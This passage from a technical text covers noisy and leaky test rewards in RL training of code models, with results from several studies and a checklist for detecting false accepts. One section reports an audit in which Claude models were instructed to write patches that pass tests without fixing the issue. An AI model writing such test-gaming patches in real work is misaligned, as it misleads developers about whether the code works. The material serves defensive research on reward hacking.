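An error rate alone doesn't determine how much damage wrong rewards do. Suppose a faulty test runner reverses every result in a group of programs, so that passes become failures and failures become passes. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, and each A changes sign. If this happens at random to a share p of groups, the average A is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

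With p at 0.2, the average update is 60% as large but still favors the right programs. Only at 0.5 does the information disappear.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how errors in the reward affect training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. Without errors, training raised the average reward on 90 other problems from 0.49 to 0.89. Reversing 5% to 20% of groups lowered the final average by less than 0.01, reversing 30% lowered it by about 0.02, and reversing 40% or more lowered it substantially. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018, so the real loss could be larger than the measured one.

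The pattern of errors also mattered. At a 10% error rate, reversing whole groups gave a final reward of 0.883, while reversing individual test results gave 0.852, though from only two runs. When a model predicted the test results instead of running the tests, the best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and they note that their controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots. A weak test suite has this kind of error. Suppose every test for the repair task has mechanics of equal rank, so that sharing the cars evenly always gives the right answer. The model writes two correct programs, three that share the cars evenly and three that crash. The first five all get a reward of 1 and an A of +0.77, so training makes the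 even-sharing programs more likely by the same amount as the correct ones. This happens every time the task comes up, so more updates can't average the error out. If the model writes no correct program, training makes only the even-sharing programs more likely.

Persistent errors don't always ruin training, however. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the right answers in the training data with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most results stayed close to those of clean training. Qwen models kept their gains on math and science even at 70%, but Llama models on the same subjects and Qwen models on graph problems got worse starting at 50%. None of these tasks involved writing code. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the general claim of robustness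 and examines whether it holds when none of the supposedly wrong answers are actually correct.

### An experiment with a leaky suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, directly tested persistent false accepts in code. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and criteria in writing before collecting the data. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five random starting points each. One version had to pass MBPP's original tests, about three per task. The other had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Zhang calls the first suite leaky and the second hardened.

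Both versions then attempted 292 new tasks from MBPP and HumanEval+, and their programs were graded with the extra tests. The version trained on the hardened suite scored only 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval for this difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as an acceptable loss.

That margin is generous, because training raised the model's scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would be a sizable part of those gains. The model still clearly improved despite the leaky tests.

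The leaky suite inflated the training reward by 8.37 points compared with the hardened suite. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each task and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. That share predicted on which tasks false accepts would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

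These failures overstate the number of wrong programs. An audit of all 2,821 cases confirmed that 47.6% of the programs were wrong. The other cases included correct programs that faulty extra tests rejected, inputs that broke the task's rules, and timeouts.

About 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests early in training, and that share stayed about the same. In most of the cases Zhang examined closely, among programs that passed the original tests, untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs about as often as trained ones. Training with the original tests seems to have rewarded mistakes the models already made, without making them noticeably more common.

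Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, and again found that the check before training predicted the false accepts. Longer runs of 800 steps also showed no growth in the share of false accepts, but they could rule out a modest increase only for the DeepSeek model. The evidence is mixed on whether the harm is greater on leaky tasks. On new leaky tasks, the hardened suite was 1.6 points better for the Qwen model and 1.4 points worse for the DeepSeek model.

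All three models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the tasks are short. Zhang also describes an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which the effects of systematic false accepts ranged from a lower plateau to a complete collapse of training, depending on the pattern of errors. The MBPP result is therefore weak evidence about stronger models, longer training or other kinds of leak.

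### How many wrong patches real suites accept

Zhang's study cites an audit in which 25% to 28.5% of tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) has since corrected those figures. Claude Sonnet 4 saw the issue, the tests and part of the developers' fix, and tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. It appeared to succeed on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, but on three of these the only passing patches were the developers' fix or a trivial variation of it. Not counting those three as successes lowers the rate to 22.4%. For R2E-Gym, the corrected result is between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks.

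The rate depends heavily on which auditor looks for the wrong patches. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8% of the 49 tasks, or 32.0% when it could not see the developers' fix. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives, since the audit counts any difference in behavior. If the difference has to appear on an input that the issue describes, the 57.8% falls to 21.8%.

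Models make fewer such mistakes when they aren't asked to. Rajan also checked 873 patches from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, all of which had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case the issue described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. The corresponding figure for R2E-Gym's training data was 5.4%. In one case, a cookie applied to every subdomain even when the user had turned that option off. No person reviewed these verdicts, and three model reviews of the SWE-agent-LM-32B patches put the share that were wrong between 6.4% and 10.5%.

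Model-written tests added to close such gaps need to be checked before use, because they can reject correct patches as well as wrong ones. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the developers' fix.

### Rewards that need no execution

A reward model avoids running tests during training and can rank two programs that both fail. Zhu and colleagues built one called CodeScaler. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepCoder with ordinary test rewards and kept the programs it wrote. They then trained CodeScaler to score programs that passed every test above those that failed any, and to give low scores to programs written for a different problem.

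When CodeScaler supplies the reward, a program with invalid syntax gets 0. A program with valid syntax and a score of z gets ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive, so invalid programs never get a higher reward than valid ones. The table gives the average score over four benchmarks after training with each kind of reward. Before this training, the 8B model scored 25.0% and the 14B model scored 31.8%.

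| Training problems | 8B, tests | 8B, CodeScaler | 14B, tests | 14B, CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 37.0% | 38.6% | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| KodCode | 33.5% | 35.3% | 37.7% | 39.4% |
| rStarCoder | 35.4% | 36.1% | 38.4% | 40.6% |

CodeScaler did better than the tests in all six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to CodeScaler's finer scores, which still distinguish between programs that all fail the tests.

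Other reward models did much worse. With DeepCoder's problems and the 8B model, AceCoder's reward model reached 33.2% and the general-purpose Skywork reached 29.3%. In a larger training run, Skywork's scores dropped rapidly while the coding model's responses kept getting longer.

CodeScaler's main attraction is that it can score new problems that have no tests. Adding 20,000 such problems to DeepCoder's 24,000 brought the 8B model to 39.6%. The CodeScaler paper presents this as a gain of 14.6 points over the untrained model, but the extra problems added only about one point, because training with CodeScaler on DeepCoder alone had already gained 13.6.

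Like SWE-RM, CodeScaler depends on tests for its training labels. Zhu and colleagues trained one version on programs labeled by KodCode's tests. A coding model trained with that version as the reward scored 11.6% on Codeforces problems, compared with 16.0% with the DeepCoder version. CodeScaler's mistakes can also persist, because if it scores a particular wrong program above a correct one, it will do so every time. It scored the correct program higher in 87.9% of pairs, but those pairs came from the same kind of training run as its training data, so it may be less accurate elsewhere.

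The researchers also tried a looser label, counting a program as good if it passed more than 70% of the tests. The average fell from 38.6% to 37.9%, although the looser label did better on CodeContests and Codeforces. This is only indirect evidence about whether a test reward should be all or nothing, because the experiment varied the labels for a reward model.

### Checks before and during training

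Before training:

1. Check every suite against correct programs, as for any other use of generated tests, and include tests that a model wrote to close a gap.
2. Have the untrained model write about 16 programs per task. Run them on the reward tests and on a stricter second suite. Start repairs with the tasks where many passing programs fail the second suite. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the apparent false accepts.
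3. Read some of those programs before changing the tests, because the stricter suite can be wrong too.
4. Look at tasks where no program passes. They may be too hard, or one wrong expected output may be blocking every correct program.
5. Set aside some tasks for evaluation, with hidden tests that never contribute to the reward.

During training, evaluate the model on the set-aside tasks at regular intervals. Run the stricter suite on a sample of rewarded programs too, and read some of them. A reward that is higher than the hidden-test result is not alarming in itself if the gap is stable, as it was in Zhang's experiment. These changes are more worrying:

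- The reward keeps rising while results on the set-aside tasks stay flat or fall.
- A growing share of rewarded programs fails the stricter suite.
- In more and more groups, every rewarded program fails the stricter suite, so that all the encouragement goes to programs that are probably wrong.
- Rewarded programs increasingly repeat the same mistake.
- With a reward model, responses suddenly get much longer, or scores rise without any improvement on the hidden tests.

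If any of these appears, developers should pause training and find the tasks responsible. After repairing the tests for those tasks, they should resume from a version of the model saved before the change began, since later versions may already have learned the mistake.
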